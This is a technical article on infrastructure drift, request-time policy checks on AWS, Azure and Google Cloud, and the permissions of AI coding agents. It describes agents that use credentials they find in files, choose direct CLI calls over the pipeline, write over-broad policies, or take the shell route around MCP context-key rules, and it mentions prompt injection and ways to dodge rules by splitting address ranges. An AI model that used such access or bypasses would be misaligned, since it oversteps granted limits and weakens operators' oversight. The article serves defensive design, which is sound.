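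Flux still uses the value in Git when it first creates the resource. For example, a team can start a program with ten copies and then let the autoscaler adjust the number. While the autoscaler controls that number, editing it in Git has no effect.

An ignore rule applies to a setting no matter who changes it or what the new value is. Flux preserves even a manual edit if no other program has claimed the setting. Suppose a team tells Terraform to ignore a security group's inbound addresses because a partner company changes its address every week. Terraform would then also ignore the change if an engineer opened the group to 0.0.0.0/0. Ignore rules suit settings where any value the other program might set is harmless, or where something else limits the values it can set.

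The rule is usually in the code, so a reviewer can question it before it takes effect. That makes it better than an unwritten agreement to ignore certain alerts.

### Writing the change into the code

Adopting a changed setting can be easy. In HashiCorp's *Run a refresh-only operation*, the reader renames a server in the console, enters the new name as a variable in HCP Terraform and starts a run, which finds nothing to change.

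New resources take more work to adopt. In HashiCorp's drift tutorial, the reader adopts a manually created security group for port 8080 by describing the group and its rule in the code, adding the group to the server's list of security groups, and importing the group and rule into the state file. The manual change had also detached the server's SSH group. The reader reverses that part by leaving the SSH group in the list, so the next apply reattaches it.

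Someone has to find every affected resource before doing this, and Yang and colleagues call the manual process slow and error-prone. Their system, NSync, automates it using the audit log. NSync discards calls that only read data, labels the rest and reduces them to their lasting effects. For example, if somebody created a server and then edited it three times, NSync keeps only the creation, because it can look up the final settings later.

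The logs contain far more reads than changes. In the five Terraform projects that the researchers used for testing, the average case produced 183 to 3,736 events, depending on the project, but only eight to ten of them changed anything.

An AI agent then receives the list of lasting changes along with the Terraform project, and writes a patch, a set of edits to the code. Applying the patch to test it could alter the live infrastructure, so the agent relies on read-only tools. One, the drift report, lists the resources that still differ from the code and shows where the code defines them. The agent revises its patch and runs the report again. Another tool lists all the agent's edits so far and makes it consider whether each was necessary.

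An ordinary Terraform plan would be a poor substitute for the drift report, because it proposes to undo the live changes and the relevant differences are hard to find among the rest of its output.

After a successful repair, the agent can record what it learned, such as how Terraform names a particular setting, in the project's notes file and consult the file the next time.

### How well NSync works

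The researchers tested NSync on 372 cases. For each, they deployed a modified version of a project's code from a separate copy, so the original copy had no record of the change. A patch counted as correct if Terraform, comparing it with the modified version, found nothing left to do except import new resources.

The baseline was a general-purpose agent with the same logs and code but without the specialised tools. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and tried each case three times.

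| Project | Resources | Cases | Baseline, one attempt | NSync, one attempt | Baseline, three attempts | NSync, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lab12 | 47 | 96 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| flask | 74 | 94 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| ssm3 | 66 | 103 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| live-score | 193 | 61 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| mega-mesh | 1,930 | 18 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
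| All | | 372 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

The three-attempt columns give the share of cases in which at least one attempt was correct. The experiment identifies the correct patch with an answer key, which a company doesn't have. A company can run a plan with each patch, but the plan won't show a new resource that is missing from both the patch and the state file. The single-attempt figure is therefore closer to what a company would get, and at that rate about one patch in five is wrong.

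Retrying helped the baseline less than it would have if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed in every case. With a success probability of 0.49 per attempt, at least one of three attempts would then have succeeded in 1 − 0.51³, or 87%, of cases. The baseline succeeded in only 71%, so it must have failed repeatedly on the same cases.

The drift report seems to have contributed most. Without it, NSync's three-attempt success rate on the live-score project fell from 0.98 to 0.60, barely above the baseline's 0.57. Labelling and reducing the log events didn't improve accuracy on that project, but it lowered the cost. The notes from earlier repairs helped overall, though NSync's single-attempt success rate on the flask project was slightly higher without them (0.70 against 0.65).

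A newer model would probably do better, but real changes may be harder than the test changes. Terraform made all the test changes, so Terraform code could always express them, and the logs contained none of the extra events that the AWS console produces.

### When adoption hides a bypass

NSync's drift report assumes that every change it finds belongs in the code. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some changes should be reversed, but leave identifying them to future work. The assumption also affects the scores. The baseline agent sometimes concluded that it should apply the existing code, which would undo the live change. The test counts this as an error, although it would be the right response to an unwanted change.

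When the engineer opened port 22 to the whole internet after her plan failed the policy test, the audit log recorded the new inbound rule. NSync would write 0.0.0.0/0 into the Terraform file. The code and the cloud would then match, so NSync's test would count the patch as a complete success. If the team merged it, the drift alert would stop, the next Terraform run would no longer close the port, and the opening would be part of the repository's approved code.

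The team can prevent this by sending the patch through the same gate as any other change and having a reviewer ask whether the original change was right. An accurate patch is easy to approve without scrutiny because its plan shows no changes to the live infrastructure. The reviewer needs to know who opened the port, why, and whether the reason still applies. NSync discards account details, timestamps and request IDs as noise, so the team should attach the original log events to the pull request.

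Whether an automated rule catches the patch depends on what the rule checks. Terraform's plan file also lists unchanged resources, so a rule that tests the resulting settings, like the one in HashiCorp's *Defining OPA Policies*, can still find 0.0.0.0/0 and reject the patch. The example in HashiCorp's *Write a Sentinel policy for a Terraform deployment* checks only servers that the plan will create or modify. A similar rule for security groups would probably miss the open port, because the plan would no longer include a change to it.

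The team should also check that its policy tests still run when a plan contains no changes. In HashiCorp's renaming example, the run ends after such a plan, with no apply step. A rule that tests the code or the complete planned result is safer here than one that tests only the differences.

If the gate rejects the patch, the port stays open until someone starts and applies another Terraform run. An ordinary CloudFormation update might not close it at all. A rejected patch should therefore trigger a reversal of the change, or at least open a ticket with an owner and a deadline.

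The review gate is also weaker after a change has been made, because a reviewer who is unsure and waits then leaves the change in place instead of holding it back. In *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that systems like NSync act only after the code and the cloud have diverged. They are building a layer that checks operations before they reach the provider.

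### Which changes to reverse automatically

Automatic reversal is fast, works at night and doesn't depend on anyone remembering to clean up. It also gives engineers a reason to use the pipeline, since direct edits don't last. It suits settings where the value in the code is known to be safe and restoring it is unlikely to interrupt a service, such as a block on public access to a storage bucket that only internal programs use.

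HashiCorp's *Use health assessments to detect infrastructure drift* advises reversing an edit that opens port 22, but doing so immediately can interrupt an emergency repair. Pulumi describes an engineer who is away from the company network when production fails. He opens a security group to every address so that he can get in, fixes the problem in 20 minutes, and forgets to close the group. A controller that ran every five minutes would have cut off his access during the repair, while a manual process might have left the group open for months. A short delay before reversal, long enough for a typical repair, would be a reasonable compromise. Emergency access that needs no open port would be better.

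A person should decide whether to reverse changes to memory, server sizes and database settings, especially during or soon after an incident, because the old value may have caused the outage. The same applies when reversing a change would make the tool replace a resource. HashiCorp warns that Terraform may unintentionally destroy or recreate infrastructure when trying to make it match the code.

Severity ratings help a team decide which changes to look at first. Two engineers who labelled Bhagvanthakur's test changes agreed with his program 96% of the time in the critical category. The team still has to work out which value is right, because restoring an old encryption key policy, for example, could lock a working application out of its own data.

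Pulumi suggests turning on automatic reversal outside production first and watching how often it succeeds. A team could also begin with one type of setting and look back through a few months of drift alerts to see how many of the changes engineers chose to keep. If they kept a third, automatic reversal would have undone many useful fixes.

Unmanaged resources have the greatest need for a person to decide what to do with them. The code contains no earlier setting to restore, so reversing them would mean deleting them. The hypothetical company with 600 such resources can't know which ones a customer depends on until it has found their owners.

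## Which checks apply to a change whatever route it takes?

A rule about deleting databases has to apply before the change, because a later check can't prevent the deletion. A pipeline gate can enforce the rule only on changes that go through the pipeline, while the cloud provider can enforce it on every change because they all go through its API.

A request-time check is a rule that the provider applies to an API request before carrying it out. Permission checks test whether the caller may perform the action, while content checks test whether the requested configuration is acceptable. The engineer who opened port 22 in the AWS console had permission to edit the security group. A content check that rejected the range 0.0.0.0/0 from any caller could have stopped her without blocking her legitimate edits.

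### One request from arrival to execution

When she saves her edit, the console sends AWS a request that contains the action, the security group, the port and the new address range. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, AWS then authenticates the caller, uses the request details to determine which policies apply, and evaluates them. The request fails at authentication if the caller's credentials have expired, and at evaluation if the caller lacks permission.

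An allowed request then goes to the service that manages the resource, which for a security group is EC2, Amazon's service for virtual servers. The service can also reject the request, for example because the address range is malformed or the group already has the maximum number of rules.

Azure adds a content check before this last step. According to Microsoft's *Azure Policy definitions effect basics*, Azure normally applies several kinds of policy before it hands a request to the service. Google Cloud also lets customers restrict the configuration of many resources. AWS has no general content check, only a few fixed settings and a feature that covers some routes.

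### How AWS combines its permission rules

AWS has six main types of permission policy, and only two of them can grant access. The others set limits.

| Policy | Applies to | Can grant access? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity policy | A user, group or role | Yes |
| Resource policy | A resource, such as a storage bucket | Yes |
| Permissions boundary | One user or role | No |
| Session policy | One temporary session | No |
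| Service control policy (SCP) | All users and roles in chosen accounts | No |
| Resource control policy (RCP) | Resources in chosen accounts | No |

According to AWS (2025), every request is denied by default unless it comes from an account's root user. AWS first checks all applicable policies for an explicit deny, and a single one blocks the request. Otherwise, an identity or resource policy must allow the action, and the action must fall within every limit that applies.

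Suppose a script resizes databases. The identity policy on its role allows it to create, modify and delete them, but a permissions boundary allows only creating and modifying. When the script obtains temporary credentials, it passes a session policy that allows only modifying. An SCP on the production account allows everything except deleting databases. The script can only modify databases, because that is the only action all four policies allow.

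The service control policy (SCP) still stops the script from deleting a database if somebody later gives the role full administrator rights in its identity policy. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, an SCP holds even if the account's administrator attaches a policy that allows every action. This partly fixes a weakness of pipeline-only write access, which is that a person who administers permissions can grant herself more. She would have to change the SCP itself, and an organisation can restrict that to a small central team.

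An SCP can also exempt one role. For example, it could deny database deletion in all the production accounts to everyone except the pipeline's role. However, that rule would not block a call made with a copy of the pipeline's credentials.

SCPs have several official exceptions. They don't restrict the management account, from which a company administers its other accounts, so they don't protect a database in that account. They also don't restrict service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act on a customer's behalf, or a few tasks such as registering for an enterprise support plan as the root user.

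SCPs also don't apply to people from outside the organisation. If a storage bucket's resource policy admits a user from another company, the bucket owner's SCP has no effect on her. An RCP can limit her access, because it applies to the bucket.

Resource policies can also weaken the limits set by session policies and permissions boundaries. Within one account, if a resource policy grants an action directly to a particular role session, AWS allows the action even when the session policy or permissions boundary leaves it out, unless a policy explicitly denies it. A security team that relies on a boundary to contain a script should also check the policies on the resources the script can reach.

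### What a permission rule can test

A permission policy can include conditions on the requested configuration. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon EC2* lists the values that a policy can test for each action. When somebody copies a storage volume, for example, these include the new volume's size, type and encryption. An SCP could therefore refuse any unencrypted copy, acting as a content check for that one setting.

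A policy can test much less about the action that adds an inbound rule to a security group. It can check the group's ID, tags, region and network, but not the port or address range. In AWS re:Post's *Is it possible to prevent certain security group rules account/org wide?*, a customer wanted to ban 0.0.0.0/0 from all security groups. The accepted answer was that no permission condition can refer to the address, but that the customer could detect the rule after it was added.

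An organisation can still forbid everyone except the pipeline from adding inbound rules to production groups. That would have stopped the engineer's change, but also kept her from opening the port to a single office address during the incident. No AWS permission policy can allow the narrow edit and refuse the wide one.

Even the broad ban can miss some ways of opening the port. An SCP that denies only the EC2 action for adding a security group rule would not stop her from modifying an existing rule, which is a separate action. She might also put a server in a security group where the port is already open, as the third command in HashiCorp's drift tutorial does.

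A policy can also test the tags on a new inbound rule, but AWS enforces such a policy only when the request includes tags, so a caller can avoid it by leaving them out.

### Settings that AWS enforces inside the service

AWS can also enforce a few configurations through declarative policies. According to AWS's *Declarative policies*, they block non-compliant actions however someone invokes them, and they keep working when AWS adds new API actions because the service itself enforces them. They also cover service-linked roles, which SCPs don't.

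The list of settings is short. For servers, networks and storage volumes, AWS's *EC2 policies* lists six:

- whether private networks can exchange traffic with the internet through an internet gateway
- whether anyone can use a server's serial console
- whether customers can share server images publicly
- which server images they can use
- the defaults for the service that gives a server information about itself
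- whether customers can share volume snapshots publicly

None of them concerns individual security group rules, but the one for internet traffic can still make an open port 22 unreachable. It uses VPC Block Public Access (a VPC is a customer's private network in AWS), which AWS (2024) describes as superseding any other setting. AWS would accept the engineer's edit, but internet traffic through a gateway wouldn't reach the server.

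The same feature would take a public website in that network offline, so most organisations would need exclusions for some networks. A version in AWS Control Tower, a service for managing many accounts, is off by default and forbids exclusions, so it suits an account that holds only internal databases. If someone detaches a declarative policy, the setting returns to its earlier state, which may be open.

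### Azure Policy

Azure Policy can test the port and address range directly. According to Microsoft, it evaluates the state of a resource regardless of who made the change or who has permission to make it. It blocks an edit to a network rule that breaks a policy, even if the person making the edit has full rights to change the rule.

*Deny inbound NSG Rule creation via Azure Policy* (Shukla, 2024) gives a policy for the port 22 problem. A network security group (NSG) is Azure's counterpart of an AWS security group. The policy denies an inbound rule if the source is 0.0.0.0/0 or one of Azure's equivalents and the port is 22, 3389, 5985, 5986 or all ports. Ports 5985 and 5986 are for managing Windows machines remotely. Azure rejects a matching request with error 403, "Forbidden", and Microsoft notes that the request never reaches the service.

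The policy compares text, so it misses some equivalent settings. It lists port 22 but not the range 20-25, which includes port 22. An engineer could also enter 0.0.0.0/1 and 128.0.0.0/1, which together cover every IPv4 address without matching 0.0.0.0/0. HashiCorp's OPA rule could miss this pair too. Few people would enter the pair by accident, but someone trying to evade the rule might.

The deny effect has several other limits:

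- It doesn't repair anything. If the port was open before somebody assigned the policy, Azure only marks the resource as non-compliant.
- Administrators can exclude part of the organisation from a policy or exempt a resource. Shukla warns that users with the right permissions can exempt their own resources.
- A request that changes only tags triggers only the policies that test tags.
- For some services, including Kubernetes, the service does the evaluation itself.

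Azure also applies deny policies after any policies that rewrite the request. If one policy turns off public access to a storage account and another denies accounts with public access, the rewritten request passes, and the engineer gets a private account instead of an error.

A content check also applies in emergencies unless someone has written an exception. Pulumi's engineer opened a security group to every address so that he could reach production from outside the company network. In Azure, Shukla's policy would have blocked that edit but allowed a rule for his own address, which would have been enough. A policy that left no such alternative could prolong an outage.

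### Deleting a resource in Azure

Azure's deny effect applies when somebody creates or updates a resource. A separate effect, denyAction, covers deletion, the only action it supports. *Generally available* (Agrawal, 2023) explains that deny blocks a request because of the resource's configuration, while denyAction blocks it because of the intended action.

An example policy from Microsoft blocks the deletion of any database account with the tag "environment" set to "prod". It also blocks the deletion of any resource group (Azure's container for related resources) that contains such an account.

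This policy can be bypassed too. Deleting the whole subscription, the unit in which a customer buys and manages Azure services, still removes the database. Deleting a parent resource also removes its children if the policy protects only the children. In Azure SQL, databases are children of a server, so a policy that covers only the databases doesn't protect them when somebody deletes the server.

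The example also depends on a tag, so a person who can edit tags could change "prod" to "test" and then delete the account. An additional deny policy could block that tag change, since Azure evaluates policies about tags on requests to change them.

### Google Cloud's organisation constraints

In Google Cloud, an administrator can write a custom constraint, a condition on the settings of a resource, and enforce it on a project, a folder of projects or the whole organisation. Google Cloud's *Manage VPC firewall rule resources by using custom constraints* includes one that blocks any new inbound firewall rule for SSH (port 22) unless every source address is in an approved range. The approved ranges are two sets of internal addresses and the range used by Identity-Aware Proxy, Google's service for reaching servers without opening them to the internet.

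To test the constraint, the reader runs a command that would open port 22 to 0.0.0.0/0. Google Cloud rejects it and returns the constraint's name and an explanation written by the administrator. The constraint lists permitted sources instead of forbidden ones, so splitting 0.0.0.0/0 into 0.0.0.0/1 and 128.0.0.0/1 doesn't get around it.

A second example in the same guide is weaker. It is meant to stop anyone from opening ports other than 80 and 443, the standard web ports, to the whole internet. But the constraint blocks a rule only when every source range in it is 0.0.0.0/0, so an engineer who adds one office address to the list can still open other ports to everyone.

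Both examples apply only when somebody creates a firewall rule. The AWS engineer edited an existing group, and the SSH constraint as written would not block the equivalent edit in Google Cloud. Google's guide is inconsistent about whether an administrator can extend the constraint to updates, since one set of instructions offers both creation and updates and another allows only creation. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator V1 API* lists combining the two as valid in general, but its *Create custom constraints* notes that behaviour differs between services. A team should test its constraint by editing an existing rule as well as creating a new one.

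A constraint on individual firewall rules doesn't apply to firewall policies, which are collections of rules and a separate resource type. Google Cloud's *Manage firewall policy resources by using custom constraints* describes constraints for them. A project administrator with permission to manage organisation policies can also override an inherited one.

Most constraints don't affect existing resources. For example, Google Cloud's *Organization policy constraints* says that machines that already have serial port access keep it after a ban. Hacking the Cloud, a reference on cloud attack techniques, found only two constraints that Google enforces retroactively. A team that adds a constraint on port 22 would therefore also need to scan for ports that are already open.

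### Admission control in Kubernetes

Kubernetes has its own API, so changes inside a cluster need their own checks. The cluster's API server authenticates the caller and checks permissions, then passes requests that would change something to admission control, which can alter the requested object or reject the request before the server stores the object. Engineers' commands and changes from Flux or Argo CD all go through these checks because they use the same API server.

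Gatekeeper is an admission controller built on Open Policy Agent, the program that tests Terraform plans in HashiCorp's tutorial. Azure Policy can manage Gatekeeper's rules. In one of Microsoft's examples, the policy accepts a program only if the name of its container image, the package from which Kubernetes starts it, matches an approved pattern. Gatekeeper rejects an image from an unknown source even if the engineer trying to run it has permission to start programs.

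The policy lists the kinds of object it covers and can exclude namespaces, the named sections into which teams divide a cluster. Anyone who can deploy to an excluded namespace can avoid the rule by deploying there. The cluster's administrators also decide what happens when Gatekeeper doesn't respond. They can let requests through unchecked or reject them, which can block deployments.

Admission control doesn't cover the cloud account around the cluster. A request to AWS to delete a disk that the cluster uses goes to the AWS API and never reaches the Kubernetes API server.

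### CloudFormation Hooks and proactive controls

AWS CloudFormation Hooks run a customer's own rules or code on a resource's complete proposed configuration, including a port and an address range, before AWS creates the resource. According to AWS's *CloudFormation Hooks*, a failed test either stops the operation or only produces a warning, depending on the customer's settings. A customer's own Hook can also run before CloudFormation deletes a resource.

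AWS Control Tower offers ready-made Hooks called proactive controls. Unlike Azure's deny effect, they run only when somebody creates or updates a resource through CloudFormation. AWS presents them as preventing non-compliant resources from being created, but its *Proactive controls* says they may not affect requests made directly through the console, the APIs, software development kits or other IaC tools.

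A Hook that rejected 0.0.0.0/0 on port 22 would have stopped the engineer from deploying the change with CloudFormation, but her console edit would still have gone through. In this respect, a Hook is more like a pipeline gate than a request-time check, although AWS runs it.

In November 2024, AWS extended Hooks to test requests to the Cloud Control API, a common interface for creating and managing many types of AWS resource. AWS (2024) says this includes requests from third-party IaC tools that use the interface. Terraform has two AWS plug-ins, and only the newer one is built on the Cloud Control API. The standard plug-in calls each service directly, so Hooks don't run on its requests. Existing Hooks don't cover the Cloud Control API until customers add it as a target.

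Customers activate the ready-made controls separately in each account and region. The hypothetical company with 50 accounts and 20 regions would need up to 1,000 activations for full coverage, though it could automate them. The controls also can't test passwords or other secrets, because CloudFormation doesn't fill in their values before calling the Hook.

A company can close the gap by combining Hooks with a permission check. If an SCP allows only the role that CloudFormation uses to change security groups, direct edits fail and the Hook tests the remaining changes. The company then needs an emergency route, because every legitimate change would depend on CloudFormation working.

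### Safeguards on the resource itself

Some protections are settings on the resource itself. Amazon's and Google's managed database services have a deletion protection setting. While it is on, the service rejects any request to delete the database, so an administrator must first turn the setting off in a separate request.

This works well against mistakes such as running a clean-up script in the wrong account, but it does little to stop a person or program that has permission to change the setting and will do so to finish the task. Terraform has a similar option, "prevent_destroy", but only Terraform enforces it, so it doesn't stop someone from deleting the same database in the console.

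An Azure resource lock can prevent deletion, or all changes, for one resource, a resource group or a whole subscription. It applies to everyone, including people whose role would otherwise permit the action, until somebody with the right permission removes it. Journey of the Geek's *Azure Authorization* (2024) compares locks with denyAction and cautions that both have limitations. A denyAction policy can't stop somebody from removing a lock, because Microsoft exempts locks from denyAction so that customers can't lock themselves out.

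Requiring approval from several people is harder, because a provider normally accepts or refuses a request without waiting for a colleague to approve it. Google's internal proxy solves this for the company's own engineers by holding a command until someone else approves it. Microsoft's system for activating administrator roles can also require approval, but the approval covers temporary use of a role, not a particular action such as a deletion.

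Dividing permissions can have much the same effect. Azure's Contributor role lets its holder delete most resources but not remove locks, so an engineer with that role can't delete a locked production database until someone else removes the lock. This fails if one person, such as a subscription's owner, can do both.

None of these safeguards covers the data inside a database. Someone who logs in and deletes every table sends the commands directly to the database, so the cloud API receives no request it could block. Protection has to come from the database's own permissions and from backups that the same login can't reach.

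### Two changes compared

The table shows which checks an organisation could have in place for the two changes. It leaves out the pipeline gate, which may also apply to changes made with an IaC tool.

| Provider | Change | Console, command line or script | IaC tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Open port 22 to the internet | Permission check, which can't test the port or address | The same, plus Hooks for CloudFormation and the Cloud Control API |
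| AWS | Delete a production database | Permission check, deletion protection | The same, plus a customer's own Hook for CloudFormation |
| Azure | Open port 22 to the internet | Permission check, deny policy | The same |
| Azure | Delete a production database | Permission check, denyAction policy, lock | The same |
| Google Cloud | Open port 22 to the internet | Permission check, custom constraint (for new rules at least) | The same |
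| Google Cloud | Delete a production database | Permission check, deletion protection, custom constraint if the service supports one for deletion | The same |

Of the three providers, only AWS has checks here that depend on the route, because Hooks run only on changes made through CloudFormation or the Cloud Control API. VPC Block Public Access makes an open port 22 less dangerous by blocking the traffic, but AWS still accepts the rule that opens the port.

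Nearly all these protections are optional. If an organisation has configured only ordinary permissions, someone with write access can make either change at any of the three providers, unless the database has deletion protection on.

A mistake in these rules can also do more damage than a mistake in a pipeline rule, because it affects every caller, including the pipeline and the autoscaler. AWS strongly recommends testing an SCP on a few accounts before applying it to the whole organisation. Microsoft suggests starting with a policy that only records violations, and warns that an enforced one might interfere with existing scripts that scale applications. Google Cloud has a dry-run mode for the same purpose.

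### What a request-time check lacks

A pipeline gate can test a whole plan, while a request-time check usually evaluates only one request. In Open Policy Agent's scoring example, the plan with one server and three autoscaling groups fails with 31 points. The provider would receive separate requests worth 1, 10, 10 and 10 points. Each is acceptable by itself, and a check that evaluates them one at a time can't add up their scores.

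A gate rejects a plan before anything has changed, but a provider can refuse a request partway through. If it refuses the fourth of five requests, Terraform has already carried out three and doesn't roll them back, so the team may have a new server without the firewall rule it needs. Testing the plan beforehand against the rule the provider enforces would avoid most such failures.

The two sets of rules are hard to keep consistent because the provider tests what a client sends, which can differ from what the code contains. HashiCorp found two reasons why the Azure policies blocked changes made through Terraform but not through the portal.

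One company banned alerts by text message. Its policy refused any request that contained the field for text-message recipients. The Terraform code didn't mention text messages, but Terraform's Azure plug-in sent the field anyway with an empty list, which Azure treated as a violation.

The other case involved a new Kubernetes cluster. The company required every cluster to have the Azure Policy add-on, which extends Azure Policy into the cluster, and the Terraform code specified it. But the plug-in made several requests, and the first one left the add-on out. Azure refused that request, so Terraform never sent the later one that would have enabled the add-on and made the cluster comply with the policy.

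HashiCorp advises customers to adjust their policies to fit the requests Terraform sends. This is harmless for the empty list, but it could allow clusters that never get the add-on, because a policy that accepts a request without the add-on would also accept a client that never sends the second request. Azure can run a different kind of policy after a request succeeds, to report a missing component or install it. The cluster would briefly lack the add-on, but Terraform could finish its work.

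A request-time check can't account for the reason behind a change. The provider receives only the caller's identity, the action and the settings, so it can enforce "nobody deletes production databases" but can't judge whether a particular deletion is justified. A request to delete a database is the same whether the team has just moved all its customers to a new one or someone has confused production with testing. In a pull request, the engineer can explain the reason and a colleague can ask whether the move is complete.

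One advantage of a request-time check is that it can use IDs that are unknown when the plan is made. If a plan creates both a security group and a server that uses it, the group has no ID until AWS creates it. By the time Terraform requests the server, it can include that ID. The cloud provider can then test a rule about which groups a server may use, if its policy language makes those IDs available. This doesn't help if the code names no group, as in Open Policy Agent's sample, because the request then contains no ID either and AWS attaches the network's default group.

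## Would an AI agent with direct credentials face any check before its change?

An AI agent that calls the cloud API with its own or borrowed credentials bypasses the pipeline gate. The provider always checks whether the credentials permit the action, but it checks the requested configuration only if somebody has enabled a rule that covers it.

Suppose the engineer who opened port 22 had instead told a coding agent that she couldn't log in to the server. A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step. The agent would find the security group and write an AWS command that lets any address connect on port 22. Her coding tool might ask her to approve the command. AWS would then check that her role is allowed to edit security groups, but not which addresses the new rule lets in, and make the change. On Azure, a deny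 policy like Shukla's would block the new rule whoever sent the request.

Agents seem to favour this direct route. When AWS launched a tool for coding agents in May 2026, it wrote that agents asked to build infrastructure tend to use the AWS command line rather than Amazon's IaC tools, and that they write access policies far broader than necessary. AWS gave no figures and was promoting a product meant to correct this behaviour. A company can instruct its agents to use the pipeline, but that instruction doesn't prevent an agent with write credentials from calling the API.

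### Where agents get their credentials

A coding agent on an engineer's laptop usually works with whatever credentials she has there. The AWS command-line tool stores named profiles, each pointing to an account and a role, and the agent can run commands under them just as she can. AWS's 2026 guidance, *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol*, notes that the developer chooses the agent's role. Without other controls, developers often choose their own administrator role, a shared development role or even a production role.

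Organisations designed those roles for people. An administrator's role may let her delete any storage bucket because she can recognise production data and stop to think. An agent with the same role can make thousands of calls in seconds without that judgment. AWS therefore tells customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow, whatever task they intended it to do.

AWS describes several ways this could go wrong. An agent cleaning up temporary files might mistake production data for them. An agent analysing storage costs might wrongly conclude that data in daily use is unused, and delete it. An attacker might plant instructions in text that the agent reads (prompt injection), or tamper with a tool that runs under the agent's credentials. AWS doesn't estimate how likely any of these scenarios is, but they mean that an administrator setting permissions has to consider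 what the agent could damage as well as what it needs. If the clean-up agent's role permits deletion only in the folder for temporary files, the agent can't delete production data by mistake.

An agent may have access to several roles at once. Since June 2026, an agent that uses Amazon's tool server can name a different profile on each command and so move between accounts within one session (AWS, 2026). Previously, the developer had to stop the session, update the credentials and restart the server, so a person chose the account. If a laptop has profiles for both testing and production, one wrong profile name can now send a command to production.

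On a hosted platform, the company assigns the agent an execution role. In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's hosting service for agents, this role applies to everything the agent does, and the platform's settings can't narrow it for a single task. The agent's code can narrow it by requesting temporary credentials with a session policy, such as one that allows only reading. AWS recommends this for each tool the agent uses. But if the execution role can delete databases, the protection depends on the code requesting the narrower credentials every time.

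Microsoft's Entra ID can give an agent its own identity. Compass Security tested these identities and found that they can hold Azure roles as powerful as Owner. It saw no restriction on assigning such roles. An owner can remove resource locks, so an agent with that role could unlock a production database and delete it.

Agents can also find credentials that nobody meant to give them. A project folder may contain an access key in a configuration file or an old script, and an agent looking for a way to finish its task can read the key. The key has whatever permissions its creator gave it, so narrowing the agent's own role doesn't limit what the agent can do with the key. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) presents a login tool for Macs that encrypts the AWS credentials it saves so that agents can't simply read them from the disk, but the tool can't protect a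 key that someone has pasted into a file.

In December 2026, AWS released a preview of separate identities for agents and other programs. 林 (2026) explains in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* that these identities use SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software. AWS checks a program's running environment against a template, then issues the program a short-lived credential. One type lasts at most an hour, and the other lasts 12 hours unless an administrator shortens it. The preview supports only Amazon's Kubernetes service and two parts of AgentCore, so it doesn't cover an agent that uses an engineer's profile on her laptop.

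Separate identities let an investigator tell which agent made a change and give a thief less time to use a stolen credential, but they don't narrow the agent's permissions. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) says that an agent under a broad role inherits that role's access, however its identity is labeled.

### What an agent's request may meet

| Layer | Who configures it | Does it apply on every route? |
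|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt in the agent tool | The person using the agent, or her employer | No, only to actions the agent takes through that tool |
| Tool server between agent and cloud | The provider, or the company if it runs its own | No, only to calls sent through the server |
| Permission check | The organisation's cloud administrators | Yes |
| Content check | Cloud administrators or a security team | On Azure and Google Cloud, yes, for the resources and actions a rule covers; on AWS, only for a few fixed settings |
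| Safeguard on the resource, such as deletion protection | Whoever manages the resource | Yes, until somebody with permission turns it off |

Of these checks, only the approval prompt routinely shows a person each action, so it can catch a mistake that the agent's role permits, such as deleting the wrong database. But the prompt runs in the agent's own software, and the cloud provider doesn't know whether anyone saw it. An engineer can often approve a whole class of commands in advance or turn the prompts off. If an agent runs overnight on a hosted platform, nobody is asked to approve its actions unless its developers have built in an approval step.

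Frequent prompts may also make the person answering them less attentive. In AWS's demonstration, the coding tool Claude Code prompts the user for permission even to search Amazon's documentation. An engineer who has approved fifty harmless searches may not read the fifty-first request closely. This is a guess, but it seems fair given that the hospital staff gave reasons for opening records without really choosing those reasons.

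One approval can also cover many changes. Amazon's tool server lets an agent write a short Python script that makes a series of API calls with the user's permissions. If the script stops every server with a certain tag, the engineer who approves it sees the code but not which servers it will stop, because the script looks them up only when it runs. A Terraform plan would have listed every server before she approved the change.

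Deletion protection is a weak safeguard against an agent that resizes databases, because on AWS the permission to resize a database also lets the agent turn the protection off. Such an agent's role shouldn't also permit deleting databases.

### The Model Context Protocol and Amazon's context keys

Many agents reach the cloud through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to tools. Agents use it to find available tools, call them with structured inputs and receive structured results. According to AWS, the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, maintains the standard. In Microsoft's example, the code editor Visual Studio Code is the host, and GitHub Copilot inside it is the client that connects to MCP servers, the programs that offer the tools.

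Amazon runs one such server, the AWS MCP Server, which became generally available in May 2026. AWS (2026) calls it a managed server for coding agents. One of its tools can call any of more than 15,000 AWS API operations.

In *Understanding IAM for Managed AWS MCP Servers*, AWS describes how this server handles an agent's request. A small program on the engineer's laptop signs the request with her AWS credentials and sends it to the server. The server authenticates it and adds two context keys, which are facts about a request that a permission policy can test. "aws:ViaAWSMCPService" is set to true, and "aws:CalledViaAWSMCP" contains the server's name. The server then forwards the request to the service that manages the resource, and that service checks whether the request is permitted.

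A policy can now treat the engineer and her agent differently even though they use the same role. In one of Amazon's examples, a rule denies the deletion of stored files if the first key is true. The engineer can still delete a file herself, but her agent can't delete one through the server. An organisation can also use an SCP to block every action that comes through these servers, or to allow only reads. The caller can't forge the keys, because AWS adds them.

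A company that runs its own MCP server doesn't get the condition keys. It can instead program the server to attach labels, called session tags, to requests for temporary credentials, and write policies that test those labels. The company then has to trust that nobody has altered the server's code.

### The route around the keys

Most coding agents can also run shell commands. If the agent uses the AWS command-line tool to delete a file, the request goes straight to AWS with the engineer's credentials but without the context keys, so the rule against deletion doesn't apply and AWS deletes the file. Amazon calls this a scope boundary in its guidance and tells customers to rely on narrow roles, permissions boundaries and SCPs for direct calls, because those apply on both routes.

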